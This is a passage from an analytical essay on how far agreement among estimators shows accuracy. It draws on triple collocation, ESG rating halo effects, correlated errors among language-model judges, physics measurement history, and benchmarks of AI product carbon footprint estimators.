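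The method assumes that the two tests have independent errors, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable if the tests have "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test". But both tests in their example are skin tests on the arm, so a patient whose immune system is too weak to react could test negative on both. The laboratory cultures suggest that this was not a large problem for missed cases, but there was no such check on false positives. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful if advanced disease in a sanatorium is easier to detect than early disease in a school.

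In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas for the estimates that such methods produce. They concluded that the estimates "have no basis" when the errors are dependent, and advised against using the approach in practice. Others have tried to repair it. For example, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data to test models that allow for dependence between tests. But an analyst has to know which tests depend on each other, and according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, this should ideally come from knowledge of how the tests work. For carbon data, the equivalent is knowing which vendors copy the same company reports or use the same emission factors.

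### Triple collocation

Geophysicists use a similar method for continuous quantities such as wind speed. Ad Stoffelen introduced *triple collocation* in 1998, and *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) sets out the mathematics. The method uses three sources that estimate the same quantity at the same places and times, such as ocean buoys, satellite radar and a weather model. It treats each source as a straight-line function of the true value plus a random error, and it assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of the true value.

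If the errors are independent, any two sources vary together only because both follow the true value. Their covariance therefore reflects the truth and contains no error. For sources A, B and C:

error variance of A = variance of A − covariance(A, B) × covariance(A, C) / covariance(B, C)

The fraction is the part of A's variance that comes from the true value, so subtracting it leaves the error.

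Suppose the true value has a variance of 1 and each source has an error variance of 0.5, so each source has a total variance of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the covariance between any two sources is 1, and the formula gives the correct error variance, 1.5 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0.5.

Now suppose that A and B use some of the same data, so that their errors have a covariance of 0.3. The covariance of A and B rises to 1.3, and the other two stay at 1:

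- A: 1.5 − 1.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.2
- B: 1.5 − 1.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.2
- C: 1.5 − 1 × 1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.73

All three sources are equally accurate, but C appears to have more than three times the error variance of A or B. The method treats the error that A and B share as part of the truth, so C seems to miss part of the truth. If C shared that error too, every covariance would be 1.3 and the estimated error variance of each source would be 0.2. That is less than half the true error variance, and no source would stand out to suggest a problem.

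A researcher could make the first of these mistakes when comparing estimates of city traffic emissions. If two inventories rely on the same federal traffic counts and a third is based on radiocarbon in the air, the third could look the least accurate simply because it is the most independent.

Replacing one of the three sources can sometimes reveal a problem. McColl and colleagues estimated the errors of the buoys and the weather model three times, using a different satellite product each time. The three sets of estimates should have differed only by sampling error. The differences were small, but too large for sampling error to explain. The researchers suspected that the assumptions were slightly violated, and noted that the method is particularly sensitive to dependence between errors.

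The violations are larger for soil moisture. Yilmaz and Crow (2014), in *Evaluation Of Assumptions In Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, tested the method on two kinds of satellite measurement and a computer model at four river basins with many instruments in the ground. They found that correlated errors generally made the method underestimate the true errors. Adding more sources wouldn't remove the problem. According to Zwieback and colleagues, fully describing the errors of five sources takes 15 numbers (five variances and ten covariances), but comparing the sources can determine only ten of them. The researcher has to supply the other five from knowledge of how the sources work.

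### Different methods and different quantities

Psychologists faced this problem when measuring traits such as honesty. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The two lie on a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. By this standard, agreement among seven language models that read the same text with the same prompt is mainly evidence of reliability. A match between a language model's score for a company's safety and the injury rate in government records would be much closer to evidence of validity.

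Campbell and Fiske also required that a measure not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. Checking this requires at least two traits and two methods. In a 1934 study, pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Their ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each pupil, the same halo effect that Berg and colleagues later found in ESG agencies.

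The invented correlations below show how the check would work for ESG ratings.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Agency 1 on safety, Agency 2 on safety | 0.45 |
| Agency 1 on environment, Agency 2 on environment | 0.50 |
| Agency 1 on safety, Agency 2 on environment | 0.40 |
| Agency 1 on safety, Agency 1 on environment | 0.65 |

The agencies' safety scores agree moderately (first row), but Agency 1's safety score predicts Agency 2's environment score almost as well, so little of the agreement is specifically about safety. One agency's scores for two different things agree more closely than two agencies' scores for the same thing (last row), which suggests a strong halo effect.

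Unlike triple collocation, this check can still be informative when the methods are partly dependent. If both agencies favour large companies on every topic, all the correlations between agencies rise together, but a researcher can still see whether the same-topic correlations are higher. Campbell and Fiske thought such relative evidence was perhaps the most anyone could hope for. However, the check can't detect an error specific to one topic. If both agencies take their safety scores from the same faulty injury database, only the correlation between their safety scores rises, and this looks like evidence of validity.

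### Whether agreement is necessary

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but two accurate estimators must agree to some extent. If both correlate at 0.9 with the true value, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. Ratings from professional ESG agencies correlate with each other at 0.54 on average, so a typical pair can't both correlate with true ESG performance at more than 0.88, assuming that there is one true performance for both to measure. One agency's ratings could still correlate perfectly with true performance if the other's correlated with it at only 0.54.

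An estimator's consistency between runs also limits how well a single run can correlate with the truth. If a language model scores the same documents twice, with independent random variation in each run, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, a single run can't correlate with the truth at more than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging several runs would raise this limit.

Agreement between providers is necessary when people treat them as interchangeable. If a government let importers calculate a carbon tariff from any approved provider's estimates, two importers of the same steel could pay very different amounts because their providers disagreed. This would be unfair even if one of the providers were exactly right.

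But an estimator can be right when all the others are wrong. Suppose a fourth provider joins the three that estimated 90, 100 and 110 tonnes for the steel, and it has the mill's own fuel records. It estimates 178 tonnes, and the true figure is 180. The average of the four is 119.5 tonnes, and the median is 105. An analyst who threw out the only accurate estimate as an outlier would get 100.

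## Evidence that estimators make the same errors

Comparing estimates of an unknown quantity can't reveal an error that all of them share. But researchers can give several estimators questions with known answers and see whether they make the same mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from language models, because researchers have run hundreds of them on the same tests.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

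Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. They used results from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on standard tests. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

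Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, so the percentages don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. Many questions have a tempting wrong option, which two students who had never met might both choose. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error. But if someone averages several models, a mistake they all make because of a tempting option does as much harm as one they learned from a common source.

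More accurate models made more similar errors. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' regression predicted that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed, rising to about 74% if each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer or underlying architecture added 7 to 8 points, and the same gain in accuracy added 5. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the effect of accuracy, but the similarity is still a problem for anyone who assembles a panel from the best models available.

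Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to the estimates that companies buy. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the effective number of estimators can't exceed about 1.5, however many models are used. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because mistakes in the human ratings look like errors that the models share.

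Shared errors also distort tests in which one model supplies the answer key. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly but none of the other 20. On those 20, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge 12 times. It therefore scores 72 instead of 60 when marked against the judge's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

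### Panels and majority votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli calculated that nine AI judges from seven companies were worth about 2.2 independent ones. In most of the tests, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label was the reference value. To test how the lack of independence affected the judges' verdicts, Kohli simulated how accurate their majority vote would have been if each had kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently.

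| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority was never clearly better than the best judge. In practice, of course, nobody knows which judge is best without some known answers.

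Agreement among the judges was still somewhat informative. On the first set, the majority was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

The obvious remedies did little. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rate from the votes alone, lowered the accuracy of the majority vote on the first set from 72.0% to 70.7%. Removing one judge improved the result in six of nine cases.

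One objection is that the reference values were human opinions. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the confusions came from labelling too many pairs as contradictions, so the models may use a stricter convention than the annotators. This objection applies less to the test of choosing the better answer, whose correct answers were fixed in advance. On that test, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours the humans, because the reference value is the majority view of the same annotators, and any mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

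Newer models also make the same errors as one another, on a subject closer to expert work. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3% right. Four models did better on their own, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

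Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because with four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of questions.

The hardest questions show where some of the shared errors came from. Several were about a document that the researchers had not given to the models, one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was newer than the models' training data, and another contained a misprint. Voting among the models can't supply information that none of them has.

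### Two models that accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler case in which two models each judge whether a claim is true. They were interested in *false agreement*, which occurs when both models accept a false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then:

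false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 4% + *r* × 16% of them. That is 4% if their errors are independent, 8.8% if the correlation is 0.3, and 20% if their errors are identical.

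The formula requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove a minimum amount of false agreement without them. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error.

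In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradictions show a false agreement of at least 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so without the correct answers they can't be distinguished from two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled data can raise the minimum above 6% without further assumptions.

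They tested fifteen openly available models. On three of their datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Using contradictions alone, they could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. This check works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all their shared errors involve no contradiction.

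Researchers could use this check on some quantities that nobody measures. For example, they could ask two models whether Firm A emits more than Firm B and, in a separate conversation, whether Firm B emits more than Firm A. If both models answer yes both times, they share an error. But if both have learned from the same industry averages and consistently name the wrong firm as the larger emitter, the check will not detect their shared error.

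### Mixing models from different companies

A common remedy for shared errors is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between errors but hardly changed false agreement. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activations. With one kind, using models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

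The reason follows from the formula. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other company is a little worse and accepts 25%, the share is 9.5%, and almost none of the benefit remains. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using two models that each accept only 15% would reduce the share to 6.8%. Some of the model families in the study did consist of a single weaker model. When the researchers left those out, mixing families made no difference with one classifier and changed the result by about one point with the other.

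Other results also suggest that whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The two judges with the most similar errors were from Anthropic and Google. In the Colombian study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Developers presumably train their models on much of the same text, and the strongest models may fail on the same hard questions whichever company made them.

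### One supply-chain model for many companies

Carbon accounting has a simpler source of shared error, because many companies multiply their spending by emission factors from the same model. *The importance of multiregional accounting for corporate carbon emissions*, a study led by Steven Davis of Stanford University, found that 75% of the 624 companies that named their type of input-output model in 2023 used a single-region model. The model that the US Environmental Protection Agency maintained until 2025 distinguishes 411 industries but treats every supplier as American. It assigns the same emissions to a dollar of steel from a coal-fired mill in China as to a dollar of steel from an American mill.

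The researchers built two versions of another model, one with only American production and one with 65 countries. The American version's estimate of the upstream emissions of 5,450 companies was about 2 billion tonnes lower, and about half of the difference was in China.

The shared error varies by industry. Switching to the international version raised the average estimated upstream emissions of construction machinery makers by 69.7% and those of chemical makers by 2.2%. Suppose the American version gives a machinery maker 100 tonnes and a chemical company 110. The international version would give them about 170 and 112, so the shared error reverses their order. It can also reverse a trend. For some Indian industries, estimated upstream emissions per dollar of revenue rose between 2010 and 2020 in the international version but fell in the American one.

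These gaps are differences between two versions of one model, not between a model and measurements. The researchers did compare the factors for cement, steel and electricity with published figures for particular countries, and the international version came closer to those figures. But they lacked detailed industry tables for 60 of the 65 countries and filled them in from the most similar economy that had them, which may introduce shared errors. There is also a commercial interest, because according to Stanford, the carbon accounting company Watershed developed the international model and Davis chairs the company's science advisory board.

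In Trellis' *Why switching to a better supply-chain model* (2026), Watershed's head of climate data said that clients' emissions estimates typically rise by 20% to 40% when they switch to an international model. A company that switches can therefore appear to have higher emissions than a competitor that doesn't, though neither has changed its suppliers. Davis and others planned to release a free international model in late 2026. If most companies adopt it, their shared error will probably shrink, but their figures will agree no more closely than before.

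### Shared code and shared expectations

Climate scientists have the same problem with their models, because modelling centres borrow code and methods from one another. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) compared 24 models' simulations of the twentieth century with the observed climate, and concluded that the 24 were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent models. Many climate models make the same error of producing a band of heavy rain south of the equator in the eastern Pacific, where little rain falls, and averaging the models doesn't remove it. Scientists know about this error because they have rainfall records. They have no records for 2100, so models that agree closely about the future could share errors of the same kind.

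Estimators can also make the same errors without sharing data or code. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how physicists measured the speed of light in the 1930s and 1940s.

| Year | Method | Speed in km per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Light split between two paths | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Light split between two paths | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Light split between two paths | 299,776 ± 14 |
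| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Light over several kilometres | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value is about 299,792.5 kilometres per second, so the earlier results were all 16 to 21 too low. The physicist Raymond Birge had reviewed the early measurements and recommended 299,776, give or take 4. In 1957 he noted that eight results from six investigators, using four entirely different methods, had agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. His explanation was that a new apparatus always has faults, and the investigator stops looking for them once the result is close to the accepted value.

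Radar engineers exposed the mistake when they used Birge's value for the speed of light to calculate distances from the travel time of radio signals, and the distances came out wrong. Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with distances surveyed on the ground, ruled out other causes, and calculated the speed of light that made them match. The survey measurements didn't depend on the speed of light, and the surveyors had no stake in its value.

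Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes an even more direct case. Around 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron whose correct value is about 2. They expected 1 and obtained 1.02. The physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

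*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) found shared errors across the history of physics. Six pre-1973 measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well with one another, but later, more precise measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, much as a company relies on a faulty emission factor. According to Jeng, Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists had understated their uncertainty for nearly all the constants in the study. The exception was a ratio that physicists knew should equal 1. Its measurements clustered so tightly around 1 that there was only a 1 in 200 probability of this happening by chance.

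People who estimate emissions face the same temptation. An accountant will search for a mistake if a Scope 3 total comes out at three times last year's, but probably won't if the two match. A developer can also build the expected answer into the method, as Climate TRACE did when it scaled its traffic predictions to another inventory.

Physicists now often hide the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. Jeng describes a group that seemed to have found particles with one third of an electron's charge, as theory predicted for quarks. The group then added a secret random number to its data, redid the calculations and only afterwards subtracted the number. The new charges were 0.19 and 0.25, which matched no major theory. Carbon accountants could do something similar by settling their factors and boundaries before they look at earlier totals or a competitor's.

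### Thirteen ways to count molecules

The physicist Jean Perrin provided a famous case in which agreement was good evidence. In the early twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. If they do, a mole (a fixed amount) of any substance should contain a fixed number of molecules, known as Avogadro's number. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* listed thirteen determinations of this number. Some came from watching tiny grains of resin drift and settle in a liquid, and others from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, or the helium that radium gives off. All thirteen lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

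Perrin knew of earlier estimates, like the physicists who measured the speed of light, so he may also have been inclined to stop at the expected answer. But the speed-of-light measurements had to be wrong by only about 0.006% to mislead everyone, an error that an investigator can easily miss or excuse. This bias could hardly have made such unrelated phenomena give the same number to within 25%. If matter were not made of molecules, there would have been no reason for the colour of the sky and the decay of radium to give even roughly the same result. The methods also relied on different instruments and theories, so a fault in one would not have affected most of the others.

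The agreement was a less reliable guide to the exact value. Eleven of the thirteen figures were too high, and their average was about 6.6, nearly 10% above the modern value. The four from suspended resin grains were 8% to 15% too high, perhaps because they shared some fault in materials or technique. Perrin's figures were excellent evidence that molecules exist, but their average was too inaccurate for a chemist who needed Avogadro's number to within 5%.

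The radiocarbon check on Vulcan, the inventory of American emissions, resembles Perrin's case. It is hard to think of a mistake in fuel records that would also change the radiocarbon in the air, so the agreement between the two estimates to within 1.4% is strong evidence for the national total. Scope 3 estimates seldom get such a check, because most methods ultimately rely on emission factors. Suppliers' fuel bills or gas measurements downwind of their factories, for example, would provide independent checks. For ESG ratings, comparing different methods may not help, even in principle. Perrin's methods all had to give the same number if molecules existed, whereas an injury rate and a survey of employees can both be accurate and still rank two companies differently.

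## Tests against expert answers and physical constraints

Many manufacturers publish a *product carbon footprint*, the greenhouse gas emissions attributed to making one product and sometimes to using and discarding it. Some publish it in an environmental product declaration, which an outside reviewer has checked. Developers of AI estimators use these figures as reference answers.

In August, Krishna Rao and colleagues at the carbon accounting company Watershed released *PCFBench* (2026), a set of 614 expert-labelled test items. Its six tasks cover the steps of calculating a product's carbon footprint, such as breaking the product into parts and finding the right data for each. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. According to Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*, the best model's total was within a factor of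 two of the expected answer for 77% of the 175 products used to test totals. This is a loose standard, since estimates of 5 and 20 kilograms would both pass for a product declared at 10.

When the models built the footprint step by step, the share within a factor of two fell to between 37% and 58%. Only 45% to 75% of these footprints satisfied conservation of mass, which requires the input materials to weigh as much as the product and waste together.

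### How wrong parts add up to a right total

In the invented example below, a model estimates the emissions from making a 1.2-kilogram electric kettle, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Part | Correct weight × factor | Correct emissions | Model's weight × factor | Model's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.5 kg × 6 | 3.0 | 0.9 kg × 6 | 5.4 |
| Plastic | 0.5 kg × 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 kg × 4 | 2.0 |
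| Electronics | 0.2 kg × 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 kg × 8 | 1.6 |
| Assembly | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 kg | 10.0 | 1.6 kg | 10.0 |

The total is exactly right because the extra steel adds 2.4 kilograms and the low factor for electronics removes 2.4. But a manufacturer who trusted the breakdown would look for cleaner steel, even though electronics cause more of the emissions. Correcting only the steel would lower the total to 7.6 kilograms and make it less accurate, so a developer who judged changes by the total alone would reject the correction.

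In *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (2025), also from Watershed, Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues had already concluded that developers need to test the parts as well as the total. Watershed sells a footprinting tool, so it benefits from evidence that general-purpose models get the steps wrong. The finding about mass is hard to attribute to bias, though, because anyone can check it by adding up the weights.

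Watershed has also tested its own tool and reported the results in the supplementary material for *Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2026). The median error against 269 published footprints was 33%. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, but one estimate in ten was at least 98% too high. An AI reviewer also searched the web for published figures to compare with parts of each calculation, and a person checked a sample of what it found. The totals were within a factor of two of the published figures 90% of the time, but the main quantities of material and energy were realistic only 75% of the time. Some of those failures may be due to poor reference values, because these quantities vary between factories.

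### Electronics and online shopping

Zhang, Schulz and Iyer (2025), in *Sustainability assessment using multimodal AI agents*, built a system that estimates a device's emissions from its name alone. One AI agent lists the parts to include and points out gaps. A second searches for specifications and for photographs of the opened device, often from repair websites or filings with the US radio regulator. Software then identifies the chips, measures the circuit board from the photograph and applies an emission factor to each part.

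The estimates for iPhones differed from Apple's published footprints by 18% on average. For seven other kinds of device, the estimates differed by 5% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues describe the estimates as within 19% of expert assessments, but they write that the company reports they used are "not ground truth", because companies don't fully disclose their boundaries and assumptions.

Only some steps in the calculation have a ground truth. A ruler is enough to check the size of a circuit board, and the system's measurements were off by about 5%. Checking the emissions per square centimetre of board would require measurements at the factories.

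A second method averages the published footprints of similar products instead of estimating from the parts. It came within 12% of Asus's figures when it used data from other Asus products. It came within 17% for Dell products, but only after the researchers calibrated it for the difference between the companies. The need for calibration suggests that the estimates partly reflect how Asus calculates footprints. Zhang and colleagues also note that a manufacturer that switched to renewable electricity should have a lower footprint than any estimate based on similar products, so the method is least suited to finding companies that have cut their emissions.

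*Eco-Amazon* (Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to add footprints to Amazon's product catalogue so that shopping websites could recommend greener items. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 159 products with published footprints. They reported rank correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship. The table converts these to the usual scale of −1 to 1.

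| Category | Products | Average error, o3-mini | Average error, Gemini | Rank correlation, o3-mini | Rank correlation, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 63 | 48 kg | 73 kg | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Home and kitchen | 44 | 103 kg | 153 kg | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Clothing | 52 | 8 kg | 8 kg | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The models were much better at ranking products by footprint than at estimating each footprint. For one Dell monitor with a published footprint of 541 kilograms, they estimated 233 and 239 kilograms. Without the published figure, their close agreement could have been mistaken for a sign of accuracy.

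As with the emissions of large and small cities, a wide range of footprints makes the ranking look better than it is. The electronics range from a computer mouse at 4 kilograms to monitors and laptops at several hundred, while clothing footprints vary less and have much lower correlations. Shoppers choose between similar items, and o3-mini sometimes ranked those in the wrong order. It gave one table nearly twice the footprint of a desk, although the table's published figure was a third lower than the desk's.

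The answer key may also contain a mistake. It lists the footprint of toilet paper as 2,040 kilograms, which is presumably the figure for a tonne of paper rather than a pack. This product alone accounts for about a fifth of o3-mini's average error in the home and kitchen category.

### How much experts differ

Experts can also grade answers when no answer key has been published. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) asked 17 experienced practitioners of life cycle assessment to review 168 answers from eleven models, without knowing which model had written each one. The practitioners judged that 37% of the answers contained inaccurate or misleading information. Some models also invented up to 40% of the sources they cited. That result is more objective, because a reviewer can check whether a source exists.

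The models date from early 2025, and about 15 reviews per model are too few to rank them. The questions were short and tested knowledge and skills, so the 37% is not an error rate for footprint estimates. Donaldson and colleagues chose expert grading because the field has no agreed ground truth. For example, published estimates of bioenergy emissions range from −56 to 163 grams per megajoule, depending on the boundaries and soil assumptions.

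*Life Cycle Assessment for Cotton* (Thylmann, 2026), written for the industry non-profit Textile Exchange, reports a test of how far experts differ when they start from the same facts. Providers of widely used farming models received a description of an imaginary cotton farm with conditions similar to those in Texas. The description fixed the harvest, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and diesel, and each provider calculated the emissions per kilogram of cotton in its usual way.

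The emissions estimates ranged from 14% below the average to 30% above it, so the highest was about 50% higher than the lowest. The models had the same main sources of emissions but used different emission factors and background data. Barrera and Konnovitch, who work for one of the six participating teams, report in *Textile Exchange's New Cotton LCA Model Comparison* that results for some other environmental impacts differed by more than 200%.

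Thylmann does not treat any of the models as better than the others. Some of the choices are matters of convention, but a real field gives off a definite amount of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas that forms when soil microbes break down fertiliser. Models that disagree about that amount can't all be right. Assessors would probably differ more in practice, because they would also have to collect the data on the farm.

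The cotton study is a better guide to how much experts disagree about the same thing than *Comparison of the environmental assessment of an identical office building* (Frischknecht, Birgisdottir and colleagues, 2019), although the building results differed much more. In the building study, 22 institutions assessed one Austrian office building from the same list of materials and the same electricity use, and their estimates of its emissions ranged from 10 to 71 kilograms per square metre a year. But each institution applied its own country's method and electricity supply. Some national grids emit up to 30 times as much per kilowatt-hour as others, and Sweden's method left out the electricity used in the building. For manufacturing the materials alone, the highest result was 2.6 times the lowest, excluding Hong Kong, which had combined several stages. Part of that gap is also real, because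 countries make cement and steel differently.

Experts also disagree about single emission factors. Zhang and colleagues hid entries in a database of materials and asked nine experts to pick the closest remaining match. The experts' figures for the same material typically varied by 47% of their average. For extruded polystyrene, which the database lists at 10.5 kilograms of emissions per kilogram, they often chose general-purpose polystyrene, listed at 3.75. The AI system, which could blend several entries instead of picking one, was off by 24% on average, compared with 144% for the experts. The system therefore reproduced the database better than the experts did, but this comparison doesn't show that the database is right.

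An AI estimator's score therefore depends on which expert wrote the answer key. In the cotton example, an AI estimate of 1.25 kilograms would be 4% below the highest expert result and 45% above the lowest.

Ulissi and colleagues argue that their tool's median error of 33% is within the range of disagreement between human practitioners. The cotton study doesn't support this, because every provider was within 30% of the average, while half the tool's estimates were more than 33% from the published figure. The tool did have a harder task, since it received only a product's name and description.

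Even if a tool's estimates always fell within the experts' range, that would only show that the tool could stand in for one of them. Experts and AI systems also use some of the same data. Most of the institutions that assessed the office building used some version of ecoinvent, a large commercial database of emission factors. Watershed's tool and Zhang and colleagues' system also use it, so some of their agreement with experts may come from shared errors.

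### Answers the model may have seen

Published footprints may also be in a language model's training data. Levi's, for example, reports a footprint of 33.4 kilograms for its 501 jeans. In Spillo and colleagues' test, o3-mini estimated 33.4 kilograms and Gemini 33.0. The prompt told the models to use a manufacturer's official figure if one existed, so recalling that figure was a correct response.

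Spillo and colleagues argue that memorised figures don't matter, because the aim is to find a product's footprint by any means. This is reasonable for the jeans, but nearly all the products in the catalogue have no published footprint, and a model that remembers the figure for 501s may be poor at estimating the footprint of an unknown brand. The test was supposed to show how well the models do on those other products. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) has the same problem. It describes choosing between estimators by their results on products from the Carbon Catalogue, a public dataset of footprints, and then applying the winner to Amazon products. A model that had memorised the Carbon Catalogue could win without being the best estimator.

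Studies in other fields provide good evidence that models memorise published numbers. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Déjà Vu*, tested 22 leading models on 12 sets of chemical measurements. On five of the sets, more than half the models reproduced published values digit for digit. Longer reasoning raised the number of such cases by 89%. *NumLeak* reports that the best models, given only a date, could recall a standard series of stock market returns with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99, though they did worse on related but less well-known series.

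Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on footprints published after the models' training data ended. They also have to stop AI agents from searching the web for the answer. They can also change a product in a way that should change its footprint, such as doubling the cotton in the jeans, and see whether the estimate changes or stays at 33.4.

### Methane releases

Satellites and aircraft can detect methane escaping from oil and gas sites because the gas absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. Researchers test the resulting leak estimates against ground truth by releasing natural gas from a pipe at a rate that a flow meter records. The test is *single-blind*, meaning that the organisers know the rate but the teams analysing the images do not. The organisers can also release no gas, to see whether a team reports a leak that isn't there.

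Stanford researchers ran a test in the Arizona desert in 2021 in which five teams analysed satellite images of methane releases of about 0.2 to 7 tonnes an hour. The teams detected 71% of the releases, and three quarters of their estimates were within 50% of the metered rate. These estimates were compared with actual emissions, whereas the best language model, which came within a factor of two on 77% of products, was compared with other estimates.

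Such a test can also reveal an error that all the teams share. An image shows roughly how much extra methane is in the air, and the analyst has to work out how fast it is escaping. A common method is:

emission rate = mass of extra methane × wind speed / length of the plume

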